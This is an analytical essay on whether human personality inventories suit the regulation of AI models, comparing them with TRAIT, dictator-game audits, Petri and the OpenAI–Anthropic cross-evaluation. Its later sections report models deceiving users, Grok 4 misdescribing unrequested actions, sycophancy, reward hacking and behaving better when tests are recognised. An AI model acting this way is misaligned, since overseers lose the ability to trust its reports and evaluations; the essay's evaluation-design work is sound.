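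The peer-reviewed article is more cautious than its preprint, although the publicity for the article is less cautious. The preprint's abstract calls personality a key factor in how well communication works. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), says that a model's style can mimic human traits and that these patterns "can be" a key factor.

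In this one case, the summarising ends at the press release, but reporting rules add further rounds. Under the Code of Practice, a provider sends a full report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, and publishes only a summary where one is needed. In Illinois, the public gets a "high-level summary" of the audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Such a summary could easily include a trait score, but it probably wouldn't have room for an explanation of reverse-keyed items and retry rules.

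The Code protects the official reader by requiring providers to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who sees the item "Is talkative" answered with "4" will have a fair idea of what an extraversion score is based on.

#### Adoption, thresholds and lost tests

Developers have already given human tests a semi-official place in their model reports. As Sühr and colleagues note, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on the SAT, the GRE and other exams with the distribution of human scores. The reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 contain similar tables. These are educational tests, and the developers chose to report the results without any regulator asking for them.

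A regulator might want an inventory because Article 55 calls for standardised protocols, and a questionnaire with fixed items, a published key and decades of use looks like one. Machine-learning researchers have shared software for running tests in a standard way, but Sühr and colleagues know of no widely adopted framework for developing and validating the tests. It is therefore much easier to find a test that everyone runs identically than one that measures what its name suggests. The BFI-44 is available in a library that a government institute helped to build, which could look like an endorsement in a briefing note, although it isn't one.

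A threshold would make small errors matter more. The Code asks providers to define measurable tiers of risk, based on capabilities and, if they wish, on propensities too. Suppose a provider required a model to score at least 4.0 on agreeableness. If the model's true score is 3.95 and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, it will pass about 31% of the time. If the provider can keep the best of three runs, the model will pass 67% of the time. Raising the requirement to 4.2 as a safety margin would cut the chance of passing on one run to less than 1%, but the provider would still be applying a precise cut-off to a trait with no established link to the risk.

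The last step is the most speculative. A regulator with a cheap score for every developer might stop paying for tests that observe behaviour, especially if the scores looked reassuring. The Code's exemption shows that rule-makers will let cheap benchmarks help excuse a model from outside evaluation, although other conditions also apply. It doesn't show that money has moved from good tests to bad ones. A cheap screening test that works can also free money for expensive tests of the models that need them.

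### The false-certification argument

Sühr and colleagues warn of what they call false certification. They argue that when a model passes a test designed for people, people may trust it with work that the test doesn't show it can do. Their example is the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. Language models' results on the exam attracted a lot of media attention. Later, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers who had cited fake cases generated by AI. Sühr and colleagues write that this shows the risk of attributing human-like abilities to AI based solely on human tests.

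The example doesn't support that conclusion. It would do so only if the lawyers trusted the software because of an exam result, and the position paper gives no evidence that they did. The paper also doesn't establish that the software used a model that had taken the exam. There are simpler explanations for citing a fake case, such as being short of time or finding the text convincing, and these could apply even if nobody had ever given a model the bar exam.

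When a person passes the bar exam, an employer can infer more about them than the exam tests. Someone who passes has usually studied law for years and knows that a case has to exist before anyone can cite it. The exam doesn't need to check this, because people who have the knowledge it does check also know this. A model can have the knowledge the exam checks and still not know that a cited case has to exist.

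Personality inventory scores may not mean the same thing for models as they do for people. A person who agrees that they do a thorough job can draw on memories of past work, whereas a model can give the same answer because training has taught it to describe itself that way. An official who reads both scores as evidence of thoroughness would be relying on a connection between answers and behavior that researchers have found only in people.

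Researchers could test the argument by giving two groups of officials or business customers the same description of a model, adding a high conscientiousness score for one group, and counting how many errors each group catches in the model's work. If the group that saw the score checked less carefully and caught fewer errors, that would be evidence that false certification happens in practice.

Sühr and colleagues also worry that labels for human traits could help developers avoid liability by shifting blame from the company to the model's supposed character. They cite a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. This case is also weak evidence, because a company can make that argument without claiming that its chatbot has a personality. A published trait score might make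 it easier to blame harmful output on the model's temperament, but nobody has shown that a court would accept this.

### What an audit would certify

Whether an independent audit protects against a weak score depends on what the auditor has to check. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Illinois law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks, which are the developers' own documents on how they manage catastrophic risk. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit also covers the developer's internal controls. Crowell & Moring describe the audits more broadly, as examining the risks of models and the measures against them.

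A framework might require a company to run a named inventory on its model five times before each release, with an average agreeableness score of at least 4.0. An auditor could confirm that staff ran it five times, that the average was 4.12 and that the right manager signed the form. The public summary would then correctly report that the developer complied, even though nobody had asked whether agreeableness has anything to do with catastrophic risk.

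An audit like this would give the score the authority of an independent auditor, even though the auditor had checked only whether the company followed its own procedure. This problem would be harder to spot than fraud because the audit would be honest.

The Illinois law contains some safeguards. According to Skadden, auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of these models, and DLA Piper reports that their findings must include recommendations. Auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other. A competent auditor could therefore write that an inventory is not a suitable way to assess the risk of a cyberattack. The first audits aren't due until 2028, so it's too early to know how often auditors will do this. Auditors will also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is hardly any accepted practice yet for judging a model's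 propensities.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily. This would make it easy to collect every developer's scores in one table, even if the table were misleading.

### Scores that follow general capability

A score can also gain credibility by correlating with something that already impresses people. Sühr and colleagues give the example of an invented benchmark, IntelliBench, whose creators claim that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. But all of these benchmarks might mostly reflect the size of the models and the amount of their training data. Agreement between the benchmarks would then be weak evidence that any of them measures what it is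 named for.

A "safety" score that rises whenever a developer trains a larger model could badly mislead a regulator. Each larger release would look safer than the last, including releases that are more dangerous because they can do more.

The validation of inventories provides some evidence of this problem. Serapio-García and colleagues note that larger and instruction-trained models, which tended to have more valid trait scores, also tended to do better at reading comprehension, question answering and reasoning. They suspect that the same mechanisms are responsible. The pattern has exceptions. For example, the smallest Llama 2-Chat model did better than the larger ones on the link between conscientiousness and valuing achievement.

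A regulator that accepted trait scores only from "validated" models would therefore mostly be selecting more capable ones. Playing a character consistently across two questionnaires doesn't make a model safer, but people could easily assume that a "validated" model is safer.

This doesn't mean that the trait scores themselves follow capability. OpenAI's models became far more capable between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 without becoming noticeably more agreeable on paper. But a regulator should check before relying on any score, because two things that both follow capability will correlate with each other:

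r(score, conduct) = r(score, capability) × r(conduct, capability)

The equation gives the expected correlation between score and conduct if capability is their only connection and the relationships are linear. If both correlate with capability at 0.6, they will correlate with each other at 0.36. A regulator might take that as modest evidence that the score predicts good conduct, when a general capability benchmark would predict it better. The inventory would add information only if it still predicted conduct among models of similar capability.

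### When the replies succeed

Defenders of a shared inventory can reply that having no shared measure is also misleading, because developers then choose their own tests and readers compare the results anyway. Current rules largely let developers make this choice. The Code leaves the choice of methods to the provider, and the New York and Illinois laws hold developers to frameworks they write themselves.

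The case for a shared inventory holds if it misleads people less than the mixture of tests it joins. It probably would for checking one developer's reported score, because an outsider could repeat the same test on the same model. The case fails for ranking developers by their trait scores. If one company reports a Big Five score and another reports results from simulated conversations, a reader can see that they measured different things. If both report agreeableness, at 3.5 and 3.6, the scores look comparable even when the two models interpret or answer the items differently, and a reader can't see that difference from the scores.

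A different reply is that weak measures improve through use. Sühr and colleagues discuss machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt's argument that shared benchmarks have driven progress in the field. Researchers didn't wait for a perfect benchmark. They could try any method that improved the result on a common test, which let people from many disciplines contribute. Serapio-García and colleagues also expect later studies to extend their validation with harder tasks and longer conversations.

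The reply works best when using a measure exposes its errors. If a correct program fails a test in a coding benchmark, researchers can tell that the test is wrong. No answer to "is talkative" can expose a faulty item in this way, so researchers could use an inventory for years without learning much about its weaknesses. To find them, they would have to keep comparing the scores with behaviour, and someone would have to pay for that work.

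A regulator also has to be willing to drop a measure that fails. The Code is fairly well designed for this. Providers must keep their frameworks up to date with the state of the art and reassess them at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. A fixed score in a statute or a long-term contract would be harder to remove, because companies that had met the requirement would have a reason to defend it and a new measure would break the series of past results. An inventory could reasonably start as a research measure with no consequences attached, because researchers can still change it easily at that stage.

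The most useful reply comes from psychologists' own rules, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association and two other bodies publish and whose current edition dates from 2014. As Sühr and colleagues summarise the Standards, test developers should define what a test measures, validate it in a specific population, administer it consistently and deal with bias and error. Under the Standards, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, not to the test itself. The SAT may help a university choose among 18-year-olds, but that doesn't make it a valid test for young children, even though a child could fill in the form and get a score.

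On this view, the BFI-44 can be valid only for a particular use, so a regulator would have to name the use before asking whether the test is valid for AI models. Detecting that a hosted model has changed requires evidence that the same model gives stable answers under a fixed protocol. A regulator that uses the score to clear a model for release needs evidence that it predicts the dangerous behaviour in question, in models of that kind, and still does so once developers know about the test. Even extensive evidence of stable answers doesn't show that the score predicts dangerous behaviour.

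The Standards would help most if a regulator wrote the permitted use into the rule and required new evidence before anyone extended it, and much less if a developer only cited them in a footnote. They also don't bind a company that advertises its model as the most conscientious on the market, or a newspaper that turns a table of profiles into a ranking.

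## Other shared measures, and what a report should state

Researchers have built several other tests that outsiders can run on any developer's model. Some keep the questionnaire format but change the questions. Others put the model in a game or a simulated job and record what it does. These measure behavior more directly, but a person or, often, another AI model has to interpret the results.

### TRAIT

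TRAIT measures the same traits as human inventories but asks about situations. Lee and colleagues started with the 71 items of the BFI-44 and the SD-3, and had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 narrower descriptions. For example, one description based on "I'm outgoing and sociable" was a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. For each description, they drew 20 everyday situations at random from a database of 6.45 million entries. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a question about each, for a total of 8,000 questions, or 1,000 per trait.

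In one question, a user takes walks to clear their mind, but they have started inviting friends, and the walks are now sociable instead of peaceful. The model chooses among four pieces of advice, such as walking alone or continuing to walk with friends. Two of the options indicate a high level of the trait and two a low level, and the score is roughly the share of questions on which the model chooses a "high" option.

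Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with the BFI-44 and with an older set of yes/no questions that a language model had written. The Big Five results are averages over eight models, seven of them small open ones.

| | BFI-44 | Yes/no set | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals when models answer freely | 53.9% | 41.7% | 3.1% |
| Answers that change with the prompt | 37.2% | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| Answers that change with option order | 62.0% | 36.7% | 33.5% |
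| Answers that change with rewording | 22.9% | 27.1% | 24.5% |
| Scores that move as a personality prompt asks | 45.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% |

The drop in refusals is TRAIT's clearest gain. A model that refuses to rate its own talkativeness will readily advise someone on how to spend an afternoon. The gain in stability is less impressive, because most of it comes from option order, and the yes/no set does about as well overall. The number of options probably matters too, since a model answering at random would change its answer 80% of the time on a five-point scale but only half the time on a yes/no question.

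The choice of situations also matters. For extraversion, the models' answers to a description's five situations split three to two 53% of the time. Five independent tosses of a coin that came up "high" a third of the time would split that way about 49% of the time. A model's advice in one situation therefore reveals little about its advice in the next, and a TRAIT score is an average over the situations GPT-4 happened to choose. Lee and colleagues rightly point out that people also behave differently in different situations.

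The Inspect Evals rerun, which used a fifth of the questions, seems to have matched the original scores less closely than its documentation suggests. The contributors write that no score differed from the original by more than two standard errors. With about 200 questions per trait, two standard errors are at most 7 percentage points, but nine of the 24 scores differed by more than that. The smaller sample alone is unlikely to explain these differences. Some of the difference may arise because Lee and colleagues averaged each answer over two arrangements of the options, while the rerun kept the options in one order.

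TRAIT doesn't fully avoid the problem of self-report either. In a single reply, the model chooses an action from a prewritten list to recommend to an imaginary user, and its choice has no consequences. Neither of Lee and colleagues' validity measures compares the scores with behaviour outside the test. Two psychology professionals could tell "high" options from "low" ones 97.5% of the time in a sample of 200 questions. This is good evidence that the questions are clear, but a capable model can presumably tell the options apart too.

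An auditor might still find TRAIT useful for tracking how one developer's training changes a model's scores. Instruction tuning raised a Llama 2 model's agreeableness score by 22.9 points, while a later round of training on people's preferences changed it by only 0.6. Asking all 8,000 questions would cost about $4 at the prices assumed earlier, with 200 input and 10 output tokens per question. Using three prompts and two option orders would bring the total to about $24.

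### Instruments built for AI

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop testing AI with traits derived from people. Test developers would start from differences in how language models behave, propose traits that could explain them, and write items for each trait. They would then give the items to a sample of models, run a factor analysis, and check the chosen items on held-out data before using the scores to predict behaviour.

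A shared measure for AI models might omit some human traits. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety and trust may mean nothing for a language model, while other traits may make sense only for models. One such trait might be a tendency to lose track of instructions in a long conversation.

The paper lists several unsolved problems with the plan. One is that researchers don't agree on what counts as one respondent. A benchmark usually treats a model as an individual, while other studies treat it as a population, either by sampling many answers or by assigning it characters. Calibrating a test on one model's characters wouldn't help a regulator compare developers.

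If each model counts as one respondent, the test developers need a representative sample of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, listed about 4,500, but many of them derive from a few base models. The usual correction for related respondents shows how much this matters:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers from models in the same family. If 4,500 models came from 30 families of 150 and ρ were 0.5, the sample would be equivalent to about 60 independent models, which is a small number for calibrating a questionnaire that measures several traits.

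Models also change quickly, so a test calibrated on last year's models may not suit this year's. And once the test became popular, developers could train for it, as they could for the BFI.

Model researchers can run experiments on the respondent, which gives them a big advantage over psychologists. They can reverse the answer options for the same model and see what changes, or give several models the same extra training before comparing them. Sühr and colleagues think such experiments could overcome some limitations of psychological and educational testing, if researchers adapt its theories and methods to machine learning.

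New items alone may not improve prediction. Contreras's instrument used items written for language models, and it didn't predict their behaviour. This single attempt counts against the idea that the main obstacle was using items worded for humans.

### Leng's behavioural audit

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, studied models' choices instead of their self-descriptions. They used dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide points and the other has no say. Their method, SUVA, is named for the *state* that the prompt sets up, the model's stated *understanding* of it, the *values* the model mentions and the *action* it takes.

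Leng and Yuan prompt the model to reason step by step before choosing. They label the values mentioned in each sentence of the reasoning, such as fairness or self-interest, and estimate how much each mention changes the probability of each choice. They use "values" only for what the text contains, and make no claim about what a model believes or feels.

The study tested two GPT, four Llama and two Mistral models. Most did not simply take the larger payoff, and many choices favoured the players' combined total. Expressed self-interest fell with capability among the GPT and Mistral models but rose among the Llama models, so a regulator couldn't assume that newer and larger models would all change in the same way.

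The game's setting changed the results a good deal. According to McCombs School of Business' *Audits Help Change a Chatbot's Bad Behavior*, some models moved by as much as 40 percentage points toward the common good when they were told they had something in common with the other player, such as a home town. Models also divided points more evenly when the game was presented as splitting a workplace bonus between two equal contributors. Suppose model A shares in 50% of neutral games and model B in 60%. If a shared home town raises A to 90% and B to 65%, the ranking reverses. A report on such an audit has to describe the game, because "generous" would be a poor summary of the result.

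Leng and Yuan found that a model's stated reasoning reliably predicted its choice. Models were more likely to share when their reasoning mentioned fairness or altruism, and less likely when it mentioned competition. But the reasoning and the choice come from the same reply, so the link doesn't show that a model would behave the same way in another conversation, let alone when handling a real customer's refund.

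The audit still has an advantage over a trait score because a result such as "the model split the points equally in 70 of 100 games" describes what happened. Readers can use it to compare two developers' models without assuming anything about personality. However, the dictator game is one of the best-known experiments in economics, so a model may well recognise it. Leng recommends repeating the audit for every new version, since the stated values can change unpredictably.

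### Petri and its AI judges

Petri tests what a model does over a long simulated conversation. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short set of instructions for a scenario. In one seed, the model advises a wealth management firm and has access to a file about an update that will, the next day, make it favour risky investments that earn the firm higher fees. An auditor model plays the firm's partner, invents the files and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or trying to preserve itself.

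In *Petri* (2025), Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took turns as auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. On the cost assumptions used earlier, this would cost nearly $1,400 per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest on most dimensions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

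Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds and used two auditors and three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 again stood out for deception. In the transcripts, it took actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the simulated user asked. An outsider can read such a transcript and disagree with the judge, but has nothing comparable to check behind an extraversion score of 3.6.

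#### What can distort the scores

Anthropic warns that Petri's scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many seeds could prompt each kind of behaviour. It considers comparisons between models more informative, but an overall ranking can also depend on the mix of seeds. Suppose model A misbehaves on 10% of misuse seeds and 40% of deception seeds, and model B on 30% and 10%. If the set contains only these two kinds, A has the lower overall rate when more than 60% of the seeds test misuse, and B has the lower rate when fewer than 60% do.

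| Seeds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% misuse, 20% deception | **16%** | 26% |
| 20% misuse, 80% deception | 34% | **14%** |

Model A looks safer with the first set, and model B with the second. Reporting misuse and deception separately removes this problem, although the choice of scenarios within each category can still affect the comparison.

The judges also introduce errors. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic also found slight signs of favouritism. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did, but its scores for other developers' models mostly matched theirs.

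Averaging the scores of several judges reduces such a bias but still favours developers with a judge on the panel. Suppose judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each lower the misbehaviour scores of their own developer's models by 0.06. The average then falls by 0.02 for those three companies' models but doesn't change for xAI's, because xAI has no judge on the panel. This probably doesn't explain Grok 4's result, since people at Anthropic examined the transcripts, but it could change the order of models with similar scores.

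Auditor models make mistakes as well. In the 2025 trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model under test in about 10% of transcripts. The auditors' style can also reveal that a conversation is a test. For example, they used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in ordinary chats.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a filter for implausible moves by the auditor, which together cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied audits for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Their "realism win rate", which reflects how hard an audit is to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and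 code to work with. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, so the artificial setting may not have distorted that result much.

Even when a scenario is convincing, a model can respond to its storyline instead of its facts. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the documents described the dumping as harmless. They may have been reacting to messages about keeping it "under wraps". A high whistleblowing score could therefore be partly due to how dramatic the seed scenarios are.

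#### Who controls the tool

Anthropic built Petri and sells some of the models that Petri ranks, which is a conflict of interest. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists the UK AI Security Institute's Red Team as a partner. An add-on called Dish can now run the audit with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. This should make the results more relevant to users, but each company's model would then be tested under different instructions, so a regulator would be comparing products instead of models.

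### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on August 27. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models, so the results apply to the models and not to ChatGPT or the Claude app.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor based on Claude simulated the conversations, and Claude Opus 4 scored them, usually without information about which model was being tested. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than the Claude models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. The Claude judge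 gave o3 some of the best scores, which suggests that any favouritism towards Claude models was not overwhelming.

OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models on conflicting instructions, attempts to bypass safeguards, made-up facts and scheming. The Claude models were strong at following the right instructions but weaker at resisting some attempts to bypass safeguards. In one of the bypass tests, part of the apparent gap came from errors by the automatic grader, and after OpenAI allowed for these, the Claude models performed about as well as o3.

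The tests for made-up facts show why an outsider needs the rate of non-answers. Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made more errors. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. The first model makes fewer errors, but 50% of its answers are correct, compared with about 56% for the second, so each company could report the figure that makes its own model look better.

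Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons. Anthropic ran Claude without extended reasoning, while OpenAI mostly left reasoning on, so "Claude Opus 4" refers to different settings in the two reports. Some of OpenAI's hostile prompts were developed against its own models, so they may miss weaknesses in other models. Anthropic left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools didn't work with that model's interface.

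The exercise was more useful for finding problems than for ranking companies. OpenAI concluded that more standardised testing software would make future rounds easier, and that government institutes could help provide it. If the companies had agreed on one set of prompts, one reasoning setting and an outside judge, readers could have compared the models much more directly.

### The measures side by side

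The costs below are for one model, at the same assumed prices as before. The estimate for dictator games assumes 2,000 games with 300 input and 300 output tokens each and leaves out the cost of labelling the reasoning.

| Measure | Cost | Reproducibility | Comparability between developers | Link to conduct | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human inventory | About $2 | Good under one fixed protocol | Poor: models may interpret and answer items differently | Weak or inconsistent | Poor: public items and obvious good answers |
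| TRAIT | $4 to $24 | Fair: profiles hold, some rankings don't | Uncertain: fewer refusals, but nobody has shown invariance | Not established | Poor to fair: the options are easy to tell apart |
| Instrument built for AI | Cheap to run, expensive to develop | Not yet known | Possible in principle | One early attempt failed | No better once the items are public |
| Dictator games | About $7 | Depends heavily on the setting | Fair for counts of identical choices | Direct within the game, unknown outside it | Fair to poor: a famous game |
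| Petri | $240 to $1,400 | Fair: auditors improvise and judges vary | Fair with the same seeds, auditors and judges | Closest to conduct, but simulated | Fair: varied scenarios, but models may notice the test |

Petri has the best claim to measure something a regulator cares about, but it rates about "fair" at best on the other points. A behavioural audit also takes more expertise to run, because someone has to write good seeds and read a sample of transcripts. The inventory is clearly ahead only on cost and on repeatability under a fixed protocol. Hiding the items or preparing parallel forms would help any of these tests somewhat, but would sacrifice public checking.

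### What a report should state

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) gives a checklist that would suit most of these tests. Researchers should report the provider, model, version, test date, temperature and other settings. They should publish the exact prompts, raw outputs and code, and describe any departure from the plan. They should also state the kind of claim they are making, because evidence that a model can label text reliably doesn't support a claim about its psychology. If a study compares several models, researchers may have to establish measurement invariance before they interpret a difference in scores as a difference in the trait.

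Lin wrote the checklist for researchers. A regulator or journalist needs a few more facts, because the company that reports a score may benefit from it:

- who ran the test, who paid, and whether the tester fixed the protocol before seeing any scores;
- how many runs the tester made, including any missing from the average;
- the share of non-answers, by item, and how the tester treated them;
- the spread of scores across prompts and languages;
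- what the model appears to know about the items;
- which uses the evidence supports, and which it doesn't.

For a Petri audit, the report should also name the auditor and judge models, list the seeds and state how many transcripts a person read.

#### One form, filled in

The form below is for Larch 2, an invented model. It covers only BFI-44 extraversion, which has five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items.

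| Entry | Larch 2 |
|---|---|
| Model | Version of August 14, 2026, through the developer's programming interface, reasoning off |
| Test dates | September 1 to 3, 2026 |
| Protocol | One item per request, fixed order, temperature 1, one attempt, non-answers left out; prompts and raw answers published |
| Runs | 20 for each of four prompts in English and Chinese; 160 made, 160 reported |
| Score, main English prompt | 3.42, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs |
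| Raw averages before flipping | 3.70 on forward-keyed items, 3.05 on reverse-keyed ones |
| Range across prompts | 3.21 to 3.60 in English, 3.48 to 3.83 in Chinese |
| Non-answers | 9% overall, 31% for "is full of energy" |
| Contamination check | Completed five of eight items with a word missing and named the trait for all eight |
| Tester | Outside auditor, paid by the developer; protocol published before testing |
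| Intended use | Detecting changes in this hosted version |
| Excluded uses | Ranking developers, predicting conduct, approving a release |

In December the auditor repeats the main English test, again with 20 runs. The version name hasn't changed, but the average has risen by 0.09 to 3.51. That is nearly four times the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is 0.08 × √(2/20), or about 0.025. Something has changed, unless the service normally varies this much from day to day, which the auditor should have checked.

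The raw averages help narrow down what changed. The average for forward-keyed items has risen from 3.70 to 4.00, and for reverse-keyed items from 3.05 to 3.30. The formulas for separating trait from habit show that the trait level has moved only from 3.33 to 3.35, while the tendency to pick high numbers has grown from 0.38 to 0.65. The auditor can report that the hosted model now answers differently and ask the developer why, but it would be wrong to report that Larch 2 has become more extraverted.

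The form doesn't allow a comparison between Larch 2 and Cedar 4, another invented model from a different company, which scored 3.55 in September. The 0.13 gap between their scores is only a third of the range of Larch 2's English scores when the prompt wording changes. Even a much larger gap could come from differences in how the two models interpret the items.

### Whether to keep the cheap inventory

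The best reason to keep an inventory is that it can be run between expensive audits. Giving one model the basic inventory every day for a year would cost about $640, while running 111 Petri scenarios every day would cost nearly $88,000. An auditor who saw a sudden change in the answers could run the expensive test early. Scoring the inventory also doesn't require an AI judge, and a student can check the scores by hand.

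False alarms would be manageable. If the auditor reacts only to changes of more than three standard errors, and the noise follows a normal distribution, each trait will produce about one false alarm a year, or about five a year across five traits.

Missed changes are a bigger worry. A developer could make a model more sycophantic without changing its answers to items such as "is talkative", and the inventory would not detect the change. The auditor would therefore have to run behavioural tests on the normal schedule, even after a year in which inventory scores stayed the same.

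The argument for dropping the inventory is that other fixed questions could serve the same purpose better. An auditor could send a model the same 50 ordinary requests every day, such as a question about mixing medicines or a customer's demand for a refund they aren't owed. A change in the replies would be about as easy to detect, and it would directly show a change in how the model handles ordinary requests. Written replies are harder to score than numbers from 1 to 5, so the auditor would need rules for comparing them, but many could be limited to a simple choice, such as granting or refusing the refund.

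An auditor who already has years of inventory results has a reason to keep using the inventory, because results from new questions would not be comparable with the earlier ones. That auditor could publish the answers item by item, without the trait names, so that nobody could rank models by agreeableness without scoring the answers themselves.
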